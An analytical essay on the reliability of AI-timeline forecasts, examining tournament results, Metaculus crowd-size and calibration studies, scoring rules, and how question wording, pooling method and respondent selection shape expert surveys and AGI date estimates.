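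The wording of the question also had a large effect. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. In a survey afterwards, they gave only a 13 percent chance that by 2070 AI would cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. The definitions differ, but about 38 percent of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years when asked to agree or disagree, while only about 26 percent had put its probability by 2070 at half or more.

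### How the tournament's near-term questions turned out

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

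| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

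The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Each of the four results alone favours the experts by only two to four to one. Multiplying these ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four.

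These results make it hard to read the superforecasters' convergence on dates for advanced AI as learning. Their forecasts converged around a late date, and on the AI questions whose answers are now known, they had predicted slower progress than occurred. The comparison is indirect, since those questions didn't ask for the date of advanced AI and the review doesn't track accuracy from stage to stage.

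Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts in both AI and green technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were closer to the truth on AI but too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50.

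The participants' median forecast was still about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero.

Further results may not settle the long-range disagreement either. Participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that if both sides expect the same results in 2030, seeing those results won't reveal which side is right about 2100.

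## What records of resolved questions show about crowd size, early forecasts and accuracy

Users of a forecasting platform can see the crowd's answer before giving their own, as many of the students in Zurich could, but their answers come in over weeks or months and concern real events. Once those events have happened, analysts can check whether forecasts converged as the crowd grew and how often the outcome fell inside the published range.

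### Spread and accuracy as a crowd grows

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, studied 626 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus with horizons of less than a year. He used the community forecast from the first quarter of each question's life, before late news could reveal the answer. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

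Each doubling of the crowd was associated with a Brier score about 0.012 lower, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher. Questions with large crowds may also differ from those with small ones, so Dillon followed the same questions as they gained forecasters. In the next table, the spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of individual forecasters' probabilities. The Brier scores come from 163 questions that ended up with 32 to 90 forecasters.

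| Number of forecasters | Spread between forecasters | Brier score of the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.211 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.209 | 0.179 |

Accuracy improved quickly up to about ten people and slowly after that. Dillon concluded that he would trust a forecast from ten people nearly as much as one from thirty. The later gains may be partly due to timing, since the thirty-second person answered later than the eighth and could have read more news.

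The spread stayed near 20 percentage points. Critics of Metaculus had argued that its points system encouraged people to enter the current median without much thought, and Metaculus' *Analysing individual contributions* confirms that a forecaster can score very well by copying the crowd. If later forecasters had increasingly done this, the spread would have narrowed. Dillon also found that the median kept moving, by 9.4 points on average between the fourth and eighth forecaster and 7.4 points between the sixteenth and thirty-second. The direction of one move did not predict the direction of the next. That counts against anchoring, because people who stay too close to the current median would move it towards new evidence in a series of small steps in the same direction.

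### What a constant spread can hide

Dillon noted that his test could miss herding that is equally common at every crowd size. Suppose a third of all forecasters, early and late, enter the current median, and the rest give independent answers that follow a bell curve. The distance between the quartiles would then be less than half what it would be for the independent answers alone, however many people joined.

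Very small crowds also complicate the comparison. With the quartile formula that most spreadsheets use, four independent forecasters would have a spread about a quarter narrower than 32 would, because a few people seldom include anyone far from the middle. Dillon's spread was slightly wider at four than at 32. Depending on how Metaculus calculated its quartiles, forecasts may therefore have converged somewhat even though the figures are flat.

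In the discussion of the study, the participant who had noticed that forecasters favor multiples of five also found that they chose the current median more often than expected, even on questions where the median wasn't a multiple of five. Some of them may have reached the same number independently, but copying would produce the same pattern. The participant also found support for Dillon's worry that popular questions are easier. Questions with forecasts close to 0 or 100 percent attract more people, and when the participant removed those questions, almost all of the apparent difference in difficulty disappeared.

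The spread in this study also leaves out each person's own doubt, which is part of the width of an AI timeline. After seeing the community's curve, a forecaster could keep her central date but narrow her own curve because the crowd seemed to agree with her. The width would shrink, but a test on yes-or-no questions would not detect it. Dillon left out date questions because the public data on past distributions were too incomplete to score.

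### Redrawing the crowd at different sizes

An analyst who has the individual forecasts can hold the question fixed and vary only the size of the crowd. The Metaculus user nikos (2023) did this in *More Is Probably More*, using questions that had drawn at least 150 forecasters in the first quarter of their lives. For a crowd of five, he picked five of those forecasters at random, calculated the community forecast that they alone would have produced, and scored it. He repeated this 5,000 times for each question and crowd size, then averaged the results.

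Larger crowds were more accurate, and the gains continued well past thirty people. Going from 100 to 200 forecasters improved the Brier score by almost the same percentage as going from 10 to 20, though a commenter thought some of the graphs flattened faster than this. Which forecasters happened to be sampled mattered much less once a sample reached about thirty people. On Dillon's questions, crowds of ten had looked nearly as accurate as crowds of thirty, so the two analyses agree that larger crowds do better but differ on how soon extra people stop helping.

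Two biases affect these results in opposite directions. A random five people often leaves out the newest forecasts, so small crowds look worse partly because their information is old. On one question, however, larger samples did worse because they nearly always included forecasts from around 10 March, which were further from the truth than those from 25 February. The second bias comes from copying. All 150 people could see the community forecast, so any five of their forecasts already reflect some of what the other 145 people knew. Five people forecasting without that information would probably do worse than the simulated crowd.

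A sample from the existing crowd also can't show what happens when different kinds of people join. A question that spreads on social media draws people unlike its earlier forecasters, and the newcomers' errors may be larger or more alike. On AI questions, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no correlation between accuracy and the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. Prieto suggested that the useful gains come before 25, as they would if the forecasters' errors had a large common part.

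### A few good forecasters or everybody

If most people in a crowd add little, a platform might do better by keeping only the best forecasters. A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. He ranked people by their record before each question opened, then recalculated the community forecast using only the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30.

The top five forecasters did worse than the combined forecast of everyone else. Groups of twenty or more beat the people they left out, but only on questions with fewer than about 200 forecasters. No small group clearly beat the whole crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters the small groups were worse. Removing the lowest-ranked people also made the crowd's forecast slightly worse. This may be because new users start with a negative reputation score, so the procedure mostly removed newcomers rather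 than bad forecasters.

The result depends on Metaculus' reputation score being a good measure of skill. Recency also matters, because a small group can go weeks without an update, while in a crowd of 300 somebody reacts to the news every day. An earlier comparison across 90 data sets found a small advantage for select groups. On the Metaculus questions, the discontinued Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by skill, performed best overall.

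Among AI forecasters, by contrast, the larger team was less accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below ten professional human forecasters, which is practically level, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. Adding forecasters helps when they are only a little weaker than the existing ones and know something different, but many of the 274 bots were presumably much weaker.

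The human results give readers of AI timelines a reason not to dismiss a crowd's disagreement as noise from its worst forecasters. However, the employee expected date questions to behave quite differently, and nobody has repeated the comparison on date questions.

### Scoring a whole curve

Metaculus reviewed its own AI forecasts in 2023 and found 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 resolved continuous ones. Continuous questions ask forecasters for a probability distribution over a number or date. On these, the community forecast scored 0.096 on average, while a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172.

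The score is the continuous ranked probability score, which can be built up from the Brier score. Since a curve over dates contains a yes-or-no forecast for each date, Metaculus takes the Brier score for every date on the scale and averages them, with the scale stretched or squeezed to a length of one:

score = ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is below x, and O(x) is 1 if the answer is below x and 0 otherwise. If a forecaster is certain of a single value, the score is the distance between that value and the answer. A score of 0.096 is therefore as good as being certain of a value that is off by about a tenth of the scale.

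The flat forecast's score depends only on where the answers fall. It is about 0.083 for an answer in the middle of the scale and 0.333 for one at either end, and it averages 0.167 if answers land evenly across the scale. The actual average, 0.172, is close to that, so the people who set the scales had not made the questions easy by centring the scales on the answers. Metaculus calculated that luck alone would close the gap between the crowd and the flat forecast less than once in a thousand times.

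Each question's score is an average over the time it was open, weighted by how long each forecast stood. This includes the final weeks, when the answer may be nearly known. A score of 0.096 can therefore combine a poor early forecast with a very good late one, but readers of an AI timeline have only early forecasts.

The score is also a poor measure of width. Suppose the errors in the centres of a series of forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, and each forecast is itself a bell curve. The table shows the effect of making the forecasts too wide or too narrow.

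| Standard deviation of each curve | Average score, in years | Outcomes between the quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 6.6 | 82 percent |
| 10 years (correct) | 5.6 | 50 percent |
| 5 years | 6.1 | 26 percent |
| 2.5 years | 6.8 | 13 percent |

Curves half as wide as they should be worsen the score by only 8 percent, but their ranges include the outcome about half as often as they should. So a forecaster with a respectable score could still give readers a very misleading range.

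Metaculus' usual logarithmic score punishes confident misses much more. In the discussion of the review, a co-author wrote that the community's worst AI misses on continuous questions were overconfident. The Metaculus Prediction was even more overconfident, because its algorithm pushed the crowd's forecast towards greater confidence. It scored 0.103 on the 88 continuous questions, slightly worse than the community's 0.096 (lower is better), although it had beaten the community on yes-or-no questions by 0.182 to 0.207. In theory, a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide, so sharpening should improve it. On these questions a sharper version did worse, so the individual curves were probably too narrow to begin with.

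### How often the answer fell inside the range

A coverage test checks width directly by counting how many outcomes fall between the quartiles, which should be about half. Even with 88 independent questions, the test is imprecise, because a perfectly calibrated crowd's quartiles could contain anywhere from about 40 to 60 percent of the outcomes by chance. Metaculus' review reported scores, rather than coverage, for its continuous questions.

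Dillon (2021), *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, had run such a test two years earlier on a much smaller set. Dillon took the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life and found that 2 of 16 numerical answers fell between the forecast's quartiles. A calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 tries if the questions were independent. If the errors were bell-shaped, that result is roughly what ranges a quarter of the correct width would produce.

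Of the 16 answers, eight implied faster progress than the crowd had forecast and eight implied slower progress, so forecasters had no shared bias about the speed of AI. They had underestimated how many things could interfere. One answer was far from the forecast because bitcoin mining had driven up the price of graphics processors. The two answers that fell inside the range were both counts of research papers, which follow a trend that is easy to extend by a year.

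The tournament that Prieto analysed provides a larger sample. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. He found where each answer fell on the Metaculus Prediction's cumulative curve, the same check that Gneiting and Ranjan use, and the 69 results were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Alone, this suggests that the widths were about right. But the crowd had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of publications. Answers that bunch near the top of the curve for one kind of question and near the bottom for another can look evenly spread when combined.

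The misses were also large. When a forecast was too optimistic, the answer was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, four times as many answers would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. Despite the prize money, these forecasts scored well below Metaculus' average for continuous questions.

The newest coverage figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with two other groups in early 2026. One of those groups, the AI Digest, had asked 421 people to forecast where various measures of AI would stand at the end of 2025. Many were junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Some also gave 80 percent intervals, ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer.

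| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88 percent | 80.9 percent | 87 percent |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60 percent | 72.6 percent | 86 percent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40 percent | 40.7 percent | 77 percent |
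| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2 percent | 0.6 percent | 73 percent |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62 percent | 82 percent | 70 percent |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58 percent |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3 percent after publication, so the coverage for that row may reflect the lower number.)

Over all seven questions, about 77 percent of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80. These forecasters look much better calibrated than the economists whose ranges were far too narrow. But the 906 intervals cover only seven outcomes, and the share that contained the outcome varied widely by question. If each person's errors were independent of everyone else's, coverage would be within about seven points of 80 percent on every question. On revenue it was 22 points short of 80 percent,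 because people had started from the same growth rates of two- or threefold a year, and revenue grew nearly fivefold.

The survey also shows how quickly an early forecast can go out of date. While it was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to about 25. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median of 40 percent was nearly exact because it combined the low forecasts with the high ones.

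### Eighteen months in which most forecasts were too slow

By late 2026, forecasters could no longer count on their errors cancelling out. The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months, including his own, with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because things they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

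| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

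Todd was more bullish than most on the first two measures and was still far too low, so most of the crowd was too low by even more. If the forecasters' errors had been mainly personal, someone well above the average would have had a good chance of being too high. Their disagreement gave no warning of this shared error. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes substantial disagreement among members of a continuing panel, with the top quarter of superforecasters expecting AI to solve at least 60 percent of the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030. If Todd's figure refers to the same problems, AI had nearly reached the superforecasters' upper quartile for 2030 before the end of 2025.

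Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and anyone who had seen the same charts and hedged in the same reasonable way would have missed in the same direction. A forecaster could have widened her own curve to cover both trends, but comparing her forecast with her neighbour's would not have shown her that she should, since both had chosen the same compromise.

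The longest-range example in Todd's review is also the most extreme. In a December 2024 survey, the median estimate among AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

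Most of these results reflect the same acceleration in AI progress, so they provide fewer independent tests than there are results. The same is true of the AI questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and some of them had been accurate. He notes that most forecasters rightly expected little visible effect on employment or economic output. Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

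The direction in which AI forecasts tend to err has also changed over time. In Dillon's 2021 sample, the crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of 41 AI developments would happen by their deadlines, but 11 did. A reader in 2021 who moved every AI date later to correct for this would have made the forecasts of the next five years worse. Moving every date earlier now because of Todd's results could also make forecasts worse.

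### The questions that nobody can score yet

Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasts of a few months to two years. Dillon limited his crowd-size study to horizons under a year because he had earlier found Metaculus poorly calibrated beyond that. In 2023, an analyst found only eight yes-or-no questions on the platform that had been open long enough to score a forecast made five years before the answer. In Prieto's tournament, accuracy was no worse at about two years than at less than one, but two years is short compared with a range that runs from 2028 to 2045.

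The older website PredictionBook, where anyone can post a prediction and record the result, has more long-range forecasts. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analysed about 47,500 of its forecasts, of which 1,369 looked more than five years ahead. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts under a year and 0.140 for those over five years. The better long-range score doesn't mean that the distant future is easier to predict, because the long-range questions were different and many were about unlikely events, where a low probability usually earns a good score.

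Calibration still got worse at longer horizons, with forecasters overestimating the likelihood of distant events more than near ones. In a correction fitted to people with at least 25 forecasts, a 60 percent forecast corresponded to an actual frequency of about 55 percent for events within a year and about 41 percent for events more than five years away. The author suspected that people hesitate to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible when it has plenty of time to happen.

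Date questions add another bias, because they resolve only when the event happens. Of 41 AI date questions that Dillon examined, seven had resolved, five of them before the crowd's 25th percentile. This does not by itself show that the crowd expected progress to be far too slow. Any well-calibrated set of long-range questions would look like this at first, because the events that happen early are counted first.

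To avoid this problem, Dillon used all 41 questions and worked out how many the crowd had expected to be resolved by then.

| Crowd's probability that the event would already have happened | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 percent | 30 | 3 |
| 25 to 50 percent | 4 | 1 |
| 50 to 75 percent | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75 percent | 5 | 2 |

Including the unresolved questions makes the crowd look a little too confident that things would happen soon, the opposite of what the seven resolved questions suggested. There are very few questions, though, and commenters thought that one of the three unresolved ones in the last row should already have counted as a yes.

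The record therefore also depends on someone resolving questions once their answers are known. After Dillon published his analysis, the author of many overdue AI questions told him he intended to resolve up to 40 of them within a few weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so.

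## Surveys and panels of AI experts

Readers usually turn to experts for AI questions that nobody can score yet. The best-known source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Thousands of researchers answered the 2023 survey. Its main result was a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three numbers, from which Grace and colleagues built a probability curve.

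### From three answers to a curve

Half of the respondents gave the numbers of years until a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for some questions. Either way, each person supplied three points on a cumulative distribution.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. Gamma curves start at year zero and trail off slowly to the right, and two settings, shape and scale, fix the whole curve. The analysts chose the settings that made this sum as small as possible:

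Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the respondent's probability for a date and qᵢ is the fitted curve's probability for the same date. Finally, they averaged all the fitted curves at each date, so the published curve is a linear pool.

A curve with two parameters can match two points exactly but seldom three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) repeated the analysis of the 2023 answers and found some very poor fits. One respondent thought an event 90 percent likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. The sum of squares treats this ten-point miss the same as turning 50 percent into 60, although it raises the odds from nine to one to several thousand to one. In roughly the worst 15 percent of fits, one of the respondent's three answers had almost no effect on the curve.

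Adamczewski tried penalizing such errors more heavily, and then tried a more flexible family of curves that pass through all three points. Individual fits improved a lot, but the pooled curve hardly changed. He suspects this is because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The choice of formula may matter little, but every formula has to extrapolate. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every occupation, half the respondents gave probabilities for 2033, 2043 and 2073. On average, they gave a 25 percent chance that this would happen by 2073. The other 75 percent falls after 2073, and how it is spread over those years depends on the fitted curves.

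### Averages, medians and a narrower curve

The method of combining the curves made a much bigger difference. Quantile averaging was unworkable because a few people gave enormous numbers. When asked how many years it would take for machines to have a 90 percent chance of doing every task, the median respondent said 50, but the mean answer was about 457,000.

Some statisticians recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10 percent and another says either 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The ordinary average is about 5 percent in both cases, while the geometric mean of the odds is 3.2 percent in the first and 1.0 percent in the second. This method fails on the survey because many respondents answered 0 or 100 percent, and a single such answer determines the result.

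That left the median at each date as the alternative to the ordinary average. The table compares the two.

| Question | Method | 20 percent by | 50 percent by | 80 percent by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Gamma curves, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Gamma curves, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

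The last row has the narrowest range, 55 years between the 20 and 80 percent points, although it combines answers to two questions whose medians are 63 years apart. A linear pool of the first two rows would reach only 65 percent by 2110, so it would reach 80 percent later than either the first row or the last. The median is narrower because it leaves out people far from the middle, and there were many of them on the occupations question. For 2080 and 2100, answers to that question formed one cluster near zero and another near 100 percent, much like the two camps in the earlier example.

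Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it partly for convenience. He is much more confident that analysts should show the range of individual answers beside the combined curve. For 2048, where his curve reaches 20 percent, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. For 2103, where it reaches 80 percent, they ranged from 25 to 100 percent.

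Earlier charts of the survey showed a much narrower band. Grace and colleagues recalculated the average many times on random redraws of their respondents and shaded the middle 95 percent of the results. That band measures only the sampling error of the average. A band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The two questions in the table describe almost the same event. In the first, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the second, machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the second date should not be much later than the first. Grace and colleagues got a median of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. (Adamczewski's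 recalculation gives 2110.)

The instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, nevertheless describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would have explained a delay. Adamczewski notes two other differences. The tasks question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, and people who have just thought about how a machine would replace a surgeon may be slower to believe that machines could replace everyone.

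Whether the survey asked for years or probabilities also had a large effect. On the tasks question, the median person who named years gave even odds within 20 years, by 2043. The median person who gave probabilities gave a 30 percent chance within 20 years and even odds within 40, by 2063. The same thing happened with simpler milestones, such as machines replacing retail salespeople. About 85 percent of the people who named a year for even odds said 2043 or earlier, while the median probability for 2043 among the half who gave probabilities was 50 percent.

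Only one of these two effects widens the published curves. The curve for each question pools both halves of the sample, so the 20-year gap between people who named years and people who gave probabilities widens it, as if the two groups disagreed about AI. The 69-year gap between the wordings widens neither curve, because each curve covers one wording. Someone who sees only the tasks curve cannot know that rewording the question would move its centre that far.

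Most readers see only that curve. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and seven of them gave a date from it. Six of the seven reported only the tasks result, and the other reported both the tasks and occupations results.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, while the median for occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The larger shift was on the question whose answers depend most on a formula's long tail.

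### A panel's date for AGI, and its condition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the existential risk tournament, has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since summer 2025. The panel's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked when AGI would arrive.

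Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead defines AGI as the first commercial system to exceed top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

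The panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, rather than forecasting its arrival directly. They also gave the year they expected the panel to agree, assuming it did so by then. The median expert put the probability at 80 percent and the year at 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and a median year of 2047.

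These dates answer a conditional question, because they leave out every future in which most panellists never agree that AGI exists, or agree only after 2100. To include those futures, a reader can multiply:

P(by a date) = P(before 2100) × P(by that date, if before 2100)

| Date | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
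| 2065 | 75 percent | 60 percent |
| 2100 | 100 percent | 80 percent |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The median answers therefore imply even odds of AGI by around 2057, about seven years later than the headline year of 2050.

The condition narrows the range even more. The conditional quartiles, 2039 and 2065, are 26 years apart. Without the condition, the lower quartile is about 2042, and the upper quartile is the date when the conditional probability reaches 93.75 percent, which is between 2065 and 2100. If the last quarter of the conditional probability is spread evenly over those years, the unconditional upper quartile is about 2091 and the width is 49 years. If the probability thins out toward 2100, the upper quartile comes earlier, but the width is still well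 above 26 years unless nearly all of the remaining probability falls just after 2065.

This is only a rough conversion, because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. For example, three experts might put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 95, 60 and 80 percent, and the probability that it arrives by 2050, given that it arrives before 2100, at 30, 50 and 90 percent. The medians, 80 and 50 percent, multiply to 40 percent. But the experts' individual probabilities of AGI by 2050 are about 29, 30 and 72 percent, with a median of 30 percent. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median.

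The quartiles also appear to be medians of the experts' individual quartiles. If so, the 26-year range reflects a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out most of the disagreement between experts, as in the earlier comparison of pooling methods.

Finally, the event being forecast is a vote by people who may not have joined the panel yet. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks sceptics will keep a majority on the panel until 2050 should answer 2050.

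### Vote shares reported as probabilities

Questions about votes had already caused a reporting error. In 2025, the institute gave panellists three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. These numbers were predicted vote shares, not probabilities. An election forecaster can expect a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote while being 90 percent sure that she will win.

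Two hypothetical panellists can give the same forecast of a panel's vote for different reasons. Ingrid is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that the panel will split evenly between "slow" and "rapid". Omar thinks progress is equally likely to be so fast that everyone votes "rapid" or so slow that everyone votes "slow". If each gives the average vote share they expect, both answer 50 percent for "rapid". Ingrid's answer reflects the disagreement she expects over how to label progress, while Omar's reflects his uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. Nobody could recover either person's probability of rapid progress from the answer alone.

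Readers pointed this out in November 2025. By early December, the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid description. One of the report's writers had defended the use of probabilities, arguing that predicting other people's judgements makes it possible to reward forecasts on questions that have no agreed answer.

The three options also restricted the answers. Even the slow description included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. People who expected much less than that still had to choose "slow", so that answer covered everything from a near standstill to systems that some readers considered close to AGI.

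The 2026 question about AGI avoids the error because panellists gave an actual probability, though it was the probability that a majority would vote to agree.

### Who gets the questionnaire, and who returns it

Early surveys show how much the result depends on whom the organisers invite. At a 2006 conference for the 50th anniversary of AI as a field, 123 people answered a question about when machines would first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent chose more than 50 years and another 41 percent chose never. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave an even chance of AI doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports both results, along with a new survey.

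In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups and asked when machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 |
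| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 |

People from the AGI conferences made up 20 percent of those invited but 42 percent of those who answered. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of these conferences and hosted the other, and they describe the participants as committed to the idea that AI research should return to general intelligence. The median for all respondents is the same as this group's, and eight to ten years earlier than those of the other three groups. Only a tenth of the Greek researchers replied, so their median may not represent their association either.

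Respondents could also tick "never". Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, so the published dates are conditional, like the panel's. Few people ticked "never" for a 50 percent chance, but 28 of the 170 did for a 90 percent chance, so the published median of 2075 comes from the other 142. If "never" counted as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers would be at about the 60th percentile of the 142 dates.

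Surveying the same people again can at least separate changes of mind from changes in a panel's membership. LEAP's eighth wave repeated a question from its first about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. But people who stay for nine months of surveys are still a selected group, and may care more about AI than those who leave.

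### Separating definitions from people

| Group | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task | 50 percent by 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50 percent by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 40 percent by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 40 percent by 2047 |
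| Metaculus users | October 2025 | One system passes a fixed set of tests | 50 percent by June 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

The first two rows come from the same survey, so the gap between them mostly reflects the wording of the questions. The next two rows share the same wording, and the small gap between them reflects who was asked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did. On LEAP, they now predict it slightly earlier than the experts.

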